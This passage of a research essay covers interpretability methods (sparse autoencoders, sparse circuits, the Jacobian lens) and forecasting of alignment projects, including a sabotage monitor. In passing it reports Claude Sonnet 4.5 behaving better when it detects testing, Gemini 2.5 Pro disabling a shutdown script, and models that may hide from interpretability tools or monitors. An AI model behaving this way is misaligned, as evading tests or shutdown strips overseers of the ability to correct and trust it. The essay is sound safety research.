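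The standard of good behaviour raises the opposite concern, scope creep. Training an AI to avoid catastrophes requires a way to recognise them, so part of this step was always necessary, and ARC had covered it by assuming a slow but reliable detector. Winer now asks for a mathematical function that scores outputs, or perhaps whole states of the world, by how good they are. That is more than ELK required, since people can decide for themselves what they want if an AI honestly reports what it knows. Winer calls this step the most neglected part of the agenda and expects it to be years before ARC can test methods for it. It would be scope creep only if ARC took on the larger goal without deciding to, and one researcher's account of the plan is not enough to tell whether it did.

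Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make human researchers obsolete. He thinks the chance that finding explanations is tractable is less than 50 percent. If the agenda fails, he thinks ARC has a good chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months. Matolcsi had already named a result that would change his mind, a single method that explains several networks trained on different mathematical tasks. According to Winer, ARC does not yet have a method that explains even one such network.

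## Sparse autoencoders and the revised aims of interpretability research

ARC accepts explanations that only an algorithm can read, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually want explanations that people can follow. They try to work out what a network computes from its weights, which are set during training, and its activations, the values it produces while processing a particular input. Their most ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer the whole network.

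In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind gave up the goal of full reverse-engineering, while some researchers at OpenAI kept it. Their disagreement involves three claims that are easy to confuse: sparse autoencoders may have failed, full reverse-engineering may be impossible with any tool, and a more modest goal may be more valuable even if full reverse-engineering is possible.

### Superposition

Studying a network by noting what each neuron responds to works poorly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives superposition as one suspected cause. On this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a pattern across several neurons and letting the patterns overlap.

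Suppose a network represents three concepts (cats, taxes and rain) with only two neurons. It can give each concept a direction 120 degrees from the others, so that cats are (1, 0), taxes are (−0.5, 0.87) and rain is (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's activation then depends on all three concepts. To check for a concept, later parts of the network multiply the two activations by the concept's two numbers and add the results. If the input mentions only cats, cats score 1 and the others score −0.5, so ignoring negative scores gives the right answer. If cats and taxes occur together, each scores only 0.5. If all three occur, the activations cancel to zero, just as if none had occurred. The arrangement therefore works well only if few concepts occur at once.

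Anyone who wants to reverse-engineer such a network has to separate the concepts. A roadmap that goes neuron by neuron leaves out this step, which the goal required all along, so separation is a discovered prerequisite. Some work on a network's internals can be done without it. For example, someone who only wants to detect mentions of cats can collect labelled examples and fit a detector for that concept's direction.

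### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on another network's activations. It works in three steps:

1. It takes the activations *x* from one layer of the original network.
2. It converts them into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero.
3. It rebuilds the activations by adding up a direction for each active latent, which gives an approximation *x̂*.

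A typical SAE learns by minimising ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (number of active latents). The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many latents at once. In the example with two neurons, an ideal SAE would have three latents, one each for cats, taxes and rain. Researchers look at which inputs activate each latent and try to name the concept it seems to represent.

Many researchers hoped sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would supply the missing step. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team saw SAEs as a possible way to make any activation interpretable, which would have made much of the field's other work far easier. An earlier Google DeepMind progress update listed the interpretability team's two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. But the prerequisite was separating the concepts, and SAEs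 were only one possible way to do that.

Researchers had difficulty telling whether the branch was working because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the latents with. Instead, they measured reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. The team lowered this error during 2024 but didn't know how low it had to be, or what a somewhat lower error would let anyone do.

### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

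Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, therefore tested SAEs on a task people already wanted done. They built classifiers to detect when a user was asking a language model for help with something harmful. Some requests included jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's safety training. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a nasty passage.

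The simplest baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations at one layer, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The SAE classifiers used a weighted sum of one or a few latents. The team trained both on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises absent from the training data. The team expected the SAE classifiers to do better on the test prompts because a classifier that relied on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training examples.

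Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts, where it scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 99.9 percent of the time. A classifier with a single latent couldn't fit the training examples. One with about 20 latents fit them and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

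The SAE also lost relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

SAEs did help the team find a fault in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this and similar problems before running the comparison, so the linear probe benefited too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could expose such faults about as well. It also found no way of combining SAEs with ordinary classifiers that consistently beat combinations of ordinary classifiers alone.

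Smith and colleagues could not say why their SAEs had performed worse, and admitted that it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues". Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts a model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE might fail at this task. Or the SAEs may have missed or blurred the relevant concepts, which better training might fix.

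The test is also weaker evidence about reverse-engineering than about detection. The researchers already knew what they were looking for and had thousands of labelled examples, so they did not need to separate all of the model's concepts. The lost information is more worrying for reverse-engineering, because an explanation built from the SAE's latents would leave it out too.

The team decided to deprioritise research on SAEs. It did not consider its own result sufficient reason to do so, and gave more weight to the poor results that several groups had found when using SAEs to steer models, to make them forget things, and for detection. It suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but still expected them to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. It also still considered interpreting the concepts in a model's activations, the step SAEs were meant to complete, a crucial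 problem. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which discusses similar negative results, also allows that some future form of SAE might do what current ones can't.

### Is full reverse-engineering out of reach?

By December 2025, Google DeepMind had given up on complete reverse-engineering, and SAEs were only part of the reason. Its other reasons included:

- Networks may spread a concept across several layers, which makes superposition harder to undo.
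- When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the disabled part did.
- AI agents now work over many steps and use outside tools, which makes their behaviour much more complicated to explain.
- Networks designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the most capable models.

The SAE errors also showed no sign of disappearing. Larger SAEs kept finding concepts in what smaller ones had treated as error, which suggests that the smaller ones had missed real parts of the model. These findings are good reason for pessimism, but they don't prove that more ambitious goals are impossible, and the team accepts that such goals might still be achievable with time and investment.

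Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks that were less tangled to begin with, instead of trying to untangle a finished one. They forced most of the weights to zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without hurting its performance. The remaining parts, called a circuit, were about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well.

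The circuit for closing quotation marks has only 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, then copies the type to the end. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, but it did badly when they removed only the circuit.

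Their most convincing result comes from a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the preceding text, and uses two brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes the list with two brackets. Two among 40 give 0.05, so the model should wrongly close a long nested list with one. The researchers predicted this kind of failure from the circuit and then found it in the whole model. The same kind of input also caused errors in ordinary dense networks of similar ability. Correctly predicting new mistakes is much better evidence for an explanation of a model than finding a plausible label for a neuron.

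*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this from circuits to single weights. It finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models one by one, far more than in dense models.

These successes come from small models and simple tasks, and Gao and colleagues picked three circuits to study by hand partly because they looked simple. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues write that such networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems, and that keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still a challenge. By their account, weight sparsity is therefore close to a dead end as a way to build the most capable models.

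Work on sparse models may still be useful as a way to learn what to look for. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal essay by an OpenAI researcher who worked on the sparse models, proposes working in stages. If researchers had a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, studying it could teach them how to make an interpretable GPT-2. The essay compares the new circuits with one published in 2022 for a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. The older circuit used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, while the new ones need about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is a little unfair because the 2022 researchers were explaining an existing model, not one trained to be sparse.

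A reader of the essay objected that full understanding is unattainable in principle, because AI systems absorb more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the difficulty, since being certain of an answer would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change it. The reader doubted that interpretability research would still deserve the name "ambitious" if researchers settled for good arguments instead of certainty.

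This is a strong objection to the idea that one person could understand everything about a large model. It is weaker against the essay's practical programme of finding explanations that pass increasingly strict tests, since engineers also work on machines that no single person fully understands. But the essay admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests its author can think of.

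### A partial view of a large model

Anthropic's researchers have meanwhile found a way to read part of what goes on inside much larger models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which shows the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. Apart from a normalising step, the lens computes *W* × *J* × *h*, where *h* is a layer's activation, *J* is the average effect of small changes at that layer on the final layer, and *W* turns the final layer into a score for every token. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to find what an activation generally makes a model likely to say, not just in one conversation.

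When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange" in the middle layers, although the model never wrote the word. The J-space is the set of activations that a few of the lens's word directions can express. It accounts for no more than 10 percent of the variation in the model's activations.

The J-space is small but has a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then swapped its representation of that sport for another one. Swapping only the part inside the J-space put the new sport in the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the part outside, which carried about 93 percent of the variation, did so in only 5 percent. Anthropic adds that with its J-space blocked, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts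 but lost its more complex reasoning.

The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to know what a model is reasoning about without completely reverse-engineering it. The word directions would be a subset of the many concept directions that the superposition hypothesis describes. But the lens finds only concepts that fit in one token, and the researchers believe it captures the underlying structure only approximately. Most of what the network represents lies outside the J-space. A safety team could reasonably treat a suspicious word in the J-space as a warning, but finding none would not rule out that the model was hiding something.

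### Is a modest goal worth more?

Google DeepMind's new aim is to help artificial general intelligence (AGI) "go well". AGI is AI that can do most of the work people do. Under the pragmatic approach, researchers choose a meaningful intermediate goal and test their progress on a proxy task, which is objective and uses today's models. They try simple methods first and develop complicated ones only if the simple ones fail.

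The main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent, apparently because it had become good at detecting when it was being tested. Researchers compared its activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction for this awareness. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Nanda (2025) uses this case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for using simple methods rather than waiting for complete understanding. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the subtraction, despite years of work on them.

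The direction might have contained something related to misbehaviour as well as awareness of the test, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the 8 percent. Google DeepMind mentions this possibility but does not think it happened. In a later experiment with the Jacobian lens, removing representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" could also bring out bad behaviour. This makes it more plausible that awareness of the test was holding back bad behaviour, though the same worry applies to both experiments.

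In another case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so an in-depth study of its internals would have added little.

The case for the ambitious aim depends more on future systems. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models, and that a method which works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. It compares understanding a network to using a debugger, which can expose several false assumptions at once, instead of adding print statements and guessing from the output. A reader added that if developers train a model on an interpretability tool's output, the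 model may learn to hide what the tool detects. The reader thought deeper understanding might be more robust to this, partly because it could show developers what had gone wrong and let them correct the cause.

Companies and academics outside the large AI developers have made related arguments. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* describes a future in which engineers trace a model's faults to their causes and fix them with precise edits. As an interpretability company, Goodfire has a commercial interest in this future. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, points to existing benefits. For example, the discovery of induction heads, components that continue patterns from earlier in a text, led to better designs for another type of language model. Such examples show that curiosity about mechanisms can bring benefits that are hard to plan, but the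 discoveries concerned parts of a network, so they don't show that anyone needs to understand a whole one.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the chance that AGI arrives in two to five years. If AGI arrives that soon, a method that helps test next year's models is probably more useful than a theory that may take a decade. The case for deeper work is stronger if there is more time, or if AI systems can do much of the work themselves. Google DeepMind limits its claim to the next researcher who joins the field, and says that ambitious reverse-engineering should continue as one of several approaches. Its results support that limited claim reasonably well.

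### The change of aim against a dated baseline

How much Google DeepMind's aim changed depends on the baseline. In December 2025, the team wrote that its guiding aim had been ambitious reverse-engineering, which it had hoped would eventually help AGI go well. The earlier progress update, which describes a plan to scale and study SAEs, is a better baseline because it is more specific and predates the change. Compared with that plan, the team lowered the priority of its old goals for the time being but did not abandon SAEs.

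If the baseline is reverse-engineering, the team has replaced its goal. The work on evaluation awareness is an addition, not a prerequisite, because the team could reverse-engineer a network without it. The new goal is narrower in that partial understanding is now enough, but broader in that it includes methods that use a model's internals without explaining them, and others that don't use the internals at all. Asked whether it is just giving up, the team replies, "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes". The change isn't scope creep, because the team decided on it and announced it.

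If the baseline is helping AGI go well, the team changed only its approach. But that goal is about as vague as "make AI safe", so the more specific proxy tasks make better baselines. Google DeepMind sensibly advises researchers to replace a proxy task when it stops tracking the real aim, but researchers should also record the date and the reason. Otherwise a project that failed its task could look as if it had moved on to a better one.

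If the researchers who kept the ambitious aim want to explain the networks that people use, building separate networks that are easier to explain is not enough. They also need a way to apply the explanations to the networks in use. Gao and colleagues have tried this with "bridges", which translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of a dense one. In two simple cases, changing a concept in the sparse model moved the dense model's answer in the expected direction, but they call these results preliminary. They also suggest building a bridged model for only a narrow subject, such as deception, which would be useful but would narrow the goal.

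*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* concedes that the field has no watertight definition of full understanding, but it proposes a test that could serve as a baseline. Researchers would replace a network's activations with the values their explanations predict, then check whether the network still performs as well. If they named the model and the required score in advance, anyone could later tell whether they had reached the ambitious goal or settled for a smaller one.

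## How each reading changes the expected duration

The monitoring team has finished the first two years of its six-year plan on schedule. It now needs another 1.5 years to develop a way of telling sabotage from honest mistakes. Adding that to the four years left in the plan gives 5.5 years. If the new step is a prerequisite the team missed, it has probably missed others, so 5.5 years may be too short. If the approach is a dead end, more time won't make it work. If the step only serves a goal larger than the original one, the original goal doesn't need the extra 1.5 years.

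### Why the usual method misses unplanned steps

Many project managers forecast finishing dates with PERT, which comes from the US Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958). For each step, an engineer estimates an optimistic time *a*, a most likely time *m* and a pessimistic time *b*. The expected time is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, and planners add up the expected times along the critical path.

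The formula approximates the mean of a beta distribution, an adjustable curve between two fixed ends. The office assumed the curve peaks at *m* and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is (*b* − *a*)/6. Finding the exact mean then requires solving a cubic equation for every step, but the simple formula comes close enough. If *m* is a quarter of the way from *a* to *b*, the exact mean is 32 percent of the way along and the formula gives 33 percent. The office admitted it had picked the beta distribution by intuition, because it had no data on how long such steps took.

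Suppose the monitoring team's engineers give each of the two remaining planned steps an optimistic time of 1 year, a likely time of 1.75 and a pessimistic time of 4. The expected time for each step is (1 + 7 + 4)/6 = 2 years, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Together, the two steps have an expected time of 4 years and a standard deviation of about 0.7. Before it noticed the missing step, the team could have told its funder that it was 98 percent sure of finishing within 5.5 years. With that step included, the same method gives only an even chance of finishing in that time.

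The 98 percent was wrong because PERT assumes that the list of activities and objectives is complete, and covers only uncertainty about the steps on it. Engineers might have allowed for missing steps in their pessimistic times, but the Navy office told them to leave out "acts of God", meaning events that no reasonable plan would anticipate. These included the failure of a research project that every expert had expected to succeed.

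The office knew that research plans change and intended to recalculate the dates as new information came in. Recalculating shows how much delay the last surprise caused, but each new forecast still leaves no time for further surprises. A team that keeps finding missing steps will therefore keep announcing dates that are too early.

PERT also underestimates duration when steps run in parallel, as its authors pointed out. If two parallel steps each take 12 months on average, with a standard deviation of one month, the average wait until both are finished is about 12.5 months, because either can be late. PERT's simplified calculation gives 12. *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis* confirms that such approximations lead to optimistic finishing dates and can identify the wrong critical path. The monitoring team's steps all run one after another, so this error doesn't affect its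 estimate.

Software engineers have had the same trouble with incomplete lists. Ovaska (2004), in *Measuring Requirement Evolution*, noted that existing measures of changing requirements assumed that all requirements were visible during the early analysis. In the e-commerce project Ovaska studied, requirements that emerged later strongly influenced the effort needed. The study covers one project and doesn't provide a rate of discovery that an alignment team could use.

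### If the step is a prerequisite

The team needs to estimate how often unplanned steps turn up so that it can allow for those it hasn't found yet. Suppose it believed at the start that projects like this one turn up an unplanned step about once every four years, but was quite unsure of that rate. It can express this belief as a Gamma distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each rate is, with a shape of 1 and a rate parameter of 4. The mean is the shape divided by the rate parameter, or 1/4 of a step per year.

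If discoveries come at random and at a steady rate, the team updates its belief by adding the number of discoveries to the shape and the number of years to the rate parameter. One discovery in two years gives a shape of 2 and a rate parameter of 6, so the mean rises to 2/6, or 1/3 a year.

At that rate, the four years of planned work should reveal another 4/3 steps on average. If each takes 1.5 years, they add two years, and the forecast becomes 7.5 years instead of 5.5.

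Even the 7.5-year estimate assumes that only the planned work reveals missing steps. While developing a way to recognise sabotage, the team might discover that it first needs a good description of the mistakes honest programmers make. Producing that description could reveal further missing steps, and so on.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a formula for this. In a shop with one clerk, new customers may arrive while the clerk is serving someone. *The Missing Piece Syndrome in Peer-to-Peer Communication* (2010) treats each new arrival as the "offspring" of the customer being served, and adds up the service times of the first customer and all their descendants. If customers arrive at a rate of *λ* and each takes time *d* on average, the clerk stays busy for an average of *d*/(1 − *λd*), provided that *λd* is less than 1.

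For the monitoring team, the known work takes the place of the first customer. Let *w* be the length of that work, 5.5 years. It reveals *λw* new steps on average, and each takes an average of *d*/(1 − *λd*), including the steps it reveals in turn. The expected total is *w* + *λw* × *d*/(1 − *λd*), which simplifies to *w*/(1 − *λd*). With *λ* = 1/3 and *d* = 1.5, *λd* is 0.5, so the team should expect 5.5/(1 − 0.5) = 11 years of work. On average, the 5.5 years of known work reveal 2.75 years of new work, which reveal another 1.375, and the sum approaches 11.

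The product *λd* is how much new work each year of work reveals, so it doesn't matter much whether the team counts a missing piece of work as one 1.5-year step or three six-month steps. *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) adds that the mean duration depends only on the average step length, so a mixture of short and long steps with the same average gives the same result.

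If *λd* is 1 or more, each year of work reveals at least another year of work, and the expected time is infinite. If each step takes 1.5 years, this happens when the discovery rate is at least 2/3 per year. Under the team's initial beliefs, there was about a 7 percent chance that the true rate was that high, and the discovery raises it to about 9 percent.

This is a problem for the figure of 11 years, which treats the mean rate as if it were the true one. If the team averages over all the rates it considers possible, the expected time is infinite, because it is infinite at some of those rates. The median is safer, since a small chance of an endless project can't make it infinite. If every unplanned step takes exactly 1.5 years, the median is 8.5 years. There is a 27 percent chance that the team will find no more unplanned steps and finish in 5.5 years, and about a 30 percent chance that it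 will need more than 11.5 years.

These figures are too rough for a grant application. The model is an illustration, and its results depend heavily on the initial belief. The team recorded 1.5 years of new work in two years, or 0.75 a year. The initial belief lowers that rate to 0.5, and without it the formula would give 22 years. The model also assumes a steady rate, which is doubtful. A team may find most of the gaps when it first tries something, so that later years go more smoothly, or it may find the worst ones only when it tests the monitor against agents that try to defeat it.

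For almost any choice of numbers, a discovered prerequisite should add more than its own length to the forecast. Even a team that had known all along that *λd* was 0.5 should add three years for a 1.5-year step. The exception is a step with enough float, which might not affect the finishing date at all.

### If the step may be a dead end

A finding that casts doubt on the approach lowers the probability that the team will ever finish. Suppose the team had given its approach a 60 percent chance of working, and it is twice as likely to discover that it needs this step if the approach will fail as if it will work. The discovery then halves the odds of success from 60:40 to 30:40, so the probability falls to 30/70, or about 43 percent.

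Under the team's initial beliefs about discovery rates, a sound approach has a one in three chance of revealing at least one unplanned step in its first two years. Calling this finding twice as likely under a doomed approach therefore requires a reason to think that doomed approaches reveal such a step two times in three. If sound projects nearly always find missing steps, finding one is little evidence that the approach is doomed. The content of the step usually matters more than its existence, and a proof that the step is impossible would reduce the probability that the approach is sound to zero.

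Because the project has a 57 percent chance of never finishing, it has no median or mean finishing date. A team that still reports "8.5 years" is giving the median for the cases in which the approach works, which a funder could easily mistake for the whole forecast. Giving the chance of finishing by a certain date is clearer. In this example, the chance of finishing within 8.5 years is 0.43 × 0.57, or about 24 percent, and the chance of ever finishing is at most 43 percent.

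The Navy office had a similar idea in 1958. When experts disagreed about whether a piece of research would succeed, it told engineers to include time for a failure and a fresh start in their pessimistic estimate. It also mentioned an alternative "deserving serious consideration", which was to estimate the time assuming success and give the probability of success separately. The alternative is better for research with a real chance of failure, because a fresh start is of little use if the idea itself is wrong.

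When only a branch may have failed, the forecast has to include the time needed to try another. Suppose the team knows two methods for telling sabotage from error, each taking 1.5 years with an independent 50 percent chance of working. Trying the second only if the first fails takes 2.25 years on average. Trying both at once takes 1.5 years, if the team has enough people. Navy Special Projects Office planners noted that their model could handle parallel alternatives by using the shortest time instead of the longest. Either way, the chance that at least one method works is 75 percent. If the two methods rely on the same assumption, that chance falls towards 50 percent and the second attempt mostly adds delay.

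### If the step serves a larger goal

If the team had promised only to flag dangerous flaws, whatever their cause, then recognising sabotage is an addition to the goal, and the project needs two finishing dates. The original goal has four years of planned work left. The larger goal, a monitor that also recognises sabotage, needs at least 5.5 years.

The team should also leave the addition out when it estimates how often it misses prerequisites. On this reading, two years have passed without a missed step. The shape of the Gamma distribution stays at 1 and the rate parameter rises to 6, so the mean rate falls from 1/4 a year to 1/6. *λd* is then 0.25, and the expected time for the original goal, again using the mean rate, is 4/(1 − 0.25), or about 5.3 years. The median is four years, because there is a 60 percent chance that the team will find no more missing steps. The forecast is therefore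 about 5 years if the team treats the work as an addition, compared with 11 if it treats the work as a missed prerequisite.

The order of the work determines whether the addition delays the original goal. If the team first develops the method for recognising sabotage, it will deliver everything late, including the monitor it promised. If it finishes the monitor first, it can deliver that on time, though it may have to retrain the monitor later to add the new ability. Separate staff could also work on the addition in parallel.

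A funder who sees only a single finishing date can tell after five years that the project is late, but not whether the team planned badly or took on more work. Additions also affect future forecasts differently from prerequisites, because a team can decide to stop making them.

Ovaska's measure can easily mix discovered prerequisites with added scope. Ovaska uses the term "requirements creep" for requirements that emerge during development and that nobody could have anticipated. Under Berry and colleagues' distinction, the original scope may have needed some of these all along. A count that combines both kinds may still predict the programmers' workload, but not when they will finish what they first promised.

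If the team narrows the goal by dropping the word "deliberate", it might finish the smaller goal in four years. It should also report that the original goal then has no finishing date.

### Comparison with forecasts of AI progress

Ord's 80 percent range for the arrival of AI that transforms the world starts three years from now, and his median is about 12 years from now. The table shows the monitoring team's chance of reaching its original goal within 3, 6 and 12 years.

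| Time available | Addition to the goal | Prerequisite | Prerequisite that also casts doubt on the approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 years | 47% | 16% | 12% |
| 12 years | 56% | 42% | 30% |

The figures combine the chance that the approach works with the chance that the team finishes in time if it does. The chance that the approach works stays at its initial 60 percent in the first two columns and is 43 percent in the last. The calculation assumes that every planned step takes exactly two years and every unplanned one 1.5. Real durations vary, so the zeros should be small positive numbers.

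Whether new work is read as an addition or a prerequisite matters most when the team has a moderate amount of time. With six years available, a team that has been asked for an addition is about three times as likely to deliver as one that has discovered a prerequisite. If AI progress is as fast as the near end of Ord's range, the reading makes almost no difference, because the team is too late even if it finds nothing more to do. With 12 years, the reading matters less than the doubt about whether the approach works at all.

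Nobody knows the deadline, but if 3, 6 and 12 years are equally likely, the chance of finishing in time is 34 percent if the step is an addition, 19 percent if it is a prerequisite, and 14 percent if it is a prerequisite that also casts doubt on the approach. Comparing medians would be more optimistic, because the median for an approach that works is 8.5 years under the prerequisite reading, which is less than 12.

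The same model gives a rough estimate of how much the extra time Amodei hopes to gain from a slower pace would help. It helps more when a team has more left to discover. Extending a six-year deadline by 1.5 years raises the chance of meeting it from 16 to 27 percent if the step is a prerequisite, but only from 47 to 51 percent if it is an addition.

### Why extra staff help less than one would expect

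Doubling the team speeds up work that people can divide, such as collecting examples of sabotaged code. But nobody can train the monitor until the labels exist, and twenty researchers would wait about as long as five for a labelling method. Serial time is the part of a schedule that adding people doesn't shorten, because each piece of work needs the results of the one before.

Steps also contain work that can't be divided among more people. If half of the team's remaining 5.5 years of work can be divided, doubling the staff cuts the time to about 4.1 years, and an unlimited staff would still need 2.75 years. These estimates are optimistic because newcomers have to learn the problem from people already busy with it.

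Some work that a chart shows as separate activities cannot be done separately. The Navy office gave the example of three activities that nobody can complete until each has been adjusted to the results of the other two. It advised planners to draw them as one activity unless they could identify independent parts. A team that is working out what counts as sabotage, how to label it and what a monitor can detect may well be in this position.

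Extra people are more useful for trying several branches at once. They can also run small tests of later steps while the current step is under way, which may reveal missing steps early enough to work on them in parallel.

### What automated researchers could speed up

AI systems that do research work quickly and don't need to sleep, so they might seem to remove the problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested this in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and flattery, each measured by public benchmarks. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, receiving scores and reading one another's results.

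Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents found a better method than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The best method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, which suggests that the agents hadn't simply found ways to raise their scores without fixing the failures.

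The comparison favors the agents because the people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefits from luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest between people and machines. The comparison is still good evidence that agents can do some work in days that would take a human team much longer, at least when a test can score every attempt.

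The expected duration also depends on how long each test takes. Training a model with one of these methods took about 30 minutes on a single chip. With 150 attempts split among five agents, each agent went through about 30 rounds, which fit into two days. Chen and colleagues point out that harder failures may appear only after AI agents have worked for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. If each round took three days, the same 30 rounds would take 90 days, however quickly the agents came up with new ideas. More agents could try more methods at once, but they would still have to wait three days to learn from each result.

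Other steps have no reliable score. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which people can check with experiments much as in ordinary science, from conceptual research, which they judge mainly by whether it convinces people who think about it. He is much more optimistic about automating empirical research, and he expects it to help with conceptual research too, for example by testing better ways to supervise AI systems whose work is hard to judge. But he warns that even AI researchers as good as the best human ones might not have enough time to do all the work.

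The agendas described above include both kinds of step. ARC's contest for estimates of random networks has a score, so automated researchers could probably make rapid progress on it. ARC also needs a standard of good behaviour, and nobody has a benchmark for checking whether such a standard is right.

The monitoring team can measure most of its planned work by counting the acts of sabotage the monitor catches. It can only partly measure the missing step, because it knows the right answers for flaws its engineers planted but not for code from an agent that hides its intentions. An automated researcher could spend weeks improving the score on planted flaws without showing that the method works on real ones.

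Suppose automation makes the four years of planned work ten times faster but leaves the unplanned steps as slow as before. The planned work then takes 0.4 years. The known new step still takes 1.5 years, and the steps that the planned work reveals still take another two, because the team meets the same gaps, only sooner. The total falls from 7.5 years to 3.9, so speeding up the planned work tenfold cuts the total by slightly less than half. Unplanned steps rise from just under half of the total to about 90 percent.

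## How each reading changes the funding decision

The funder of the monitoring team can't recover what it has spent on two years of work. It now has to decide whether finishing the project is worth the remaining cost. Economists have studied the same decision for power stations and new drugs, where costs are also hard to predict and an abandoned project leaves the investor with very little.

### Pindyck's rule

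In *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, Pindyck (1992) derives a rule for such projects. The investor should continue as long as the expected cost to completion is below a critical value. Expected cost to completion is the average further spending needed to finish, so it excludes money already spent.

In his example, the first phase of a project costs $1 and has a 50% chance of finishing it. Otherwise the project needs a second phase costing $4. The finished project is worth $2.80. An investor committed to finishing expects to spend 1 + 0.5 × 4 = $3, and so to lose $0.20. An investor who stops if the second phase proves necessary spends $1 for a 50% chance of $2.80, and so expects to gain 0.5 × 2.8 − 1 = $0.40. Being able to stop is therefore worth the difference, $0.60.

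Now suppose the second phase costs only $2. If it proves necessary, the investor should pay for it, because the $2 buys something worth $2.80. The project then costs $3 in total and loses $0.20, but stopping after the first phase would have lost $1. The overall loss therefore doesn't show that funding the second phase was a mistake.

### Uncertainty inside and outside the project

Pindyck uses the term "technical uncertainty" for uncertainty about how much time, effort and material a project will take. Only doing the work resolves it. The uncertainty behind unplanned research steps is mostly technical. The monitoring team, for example, didn't learn that it couldn't label its examples until it tried to sort them.

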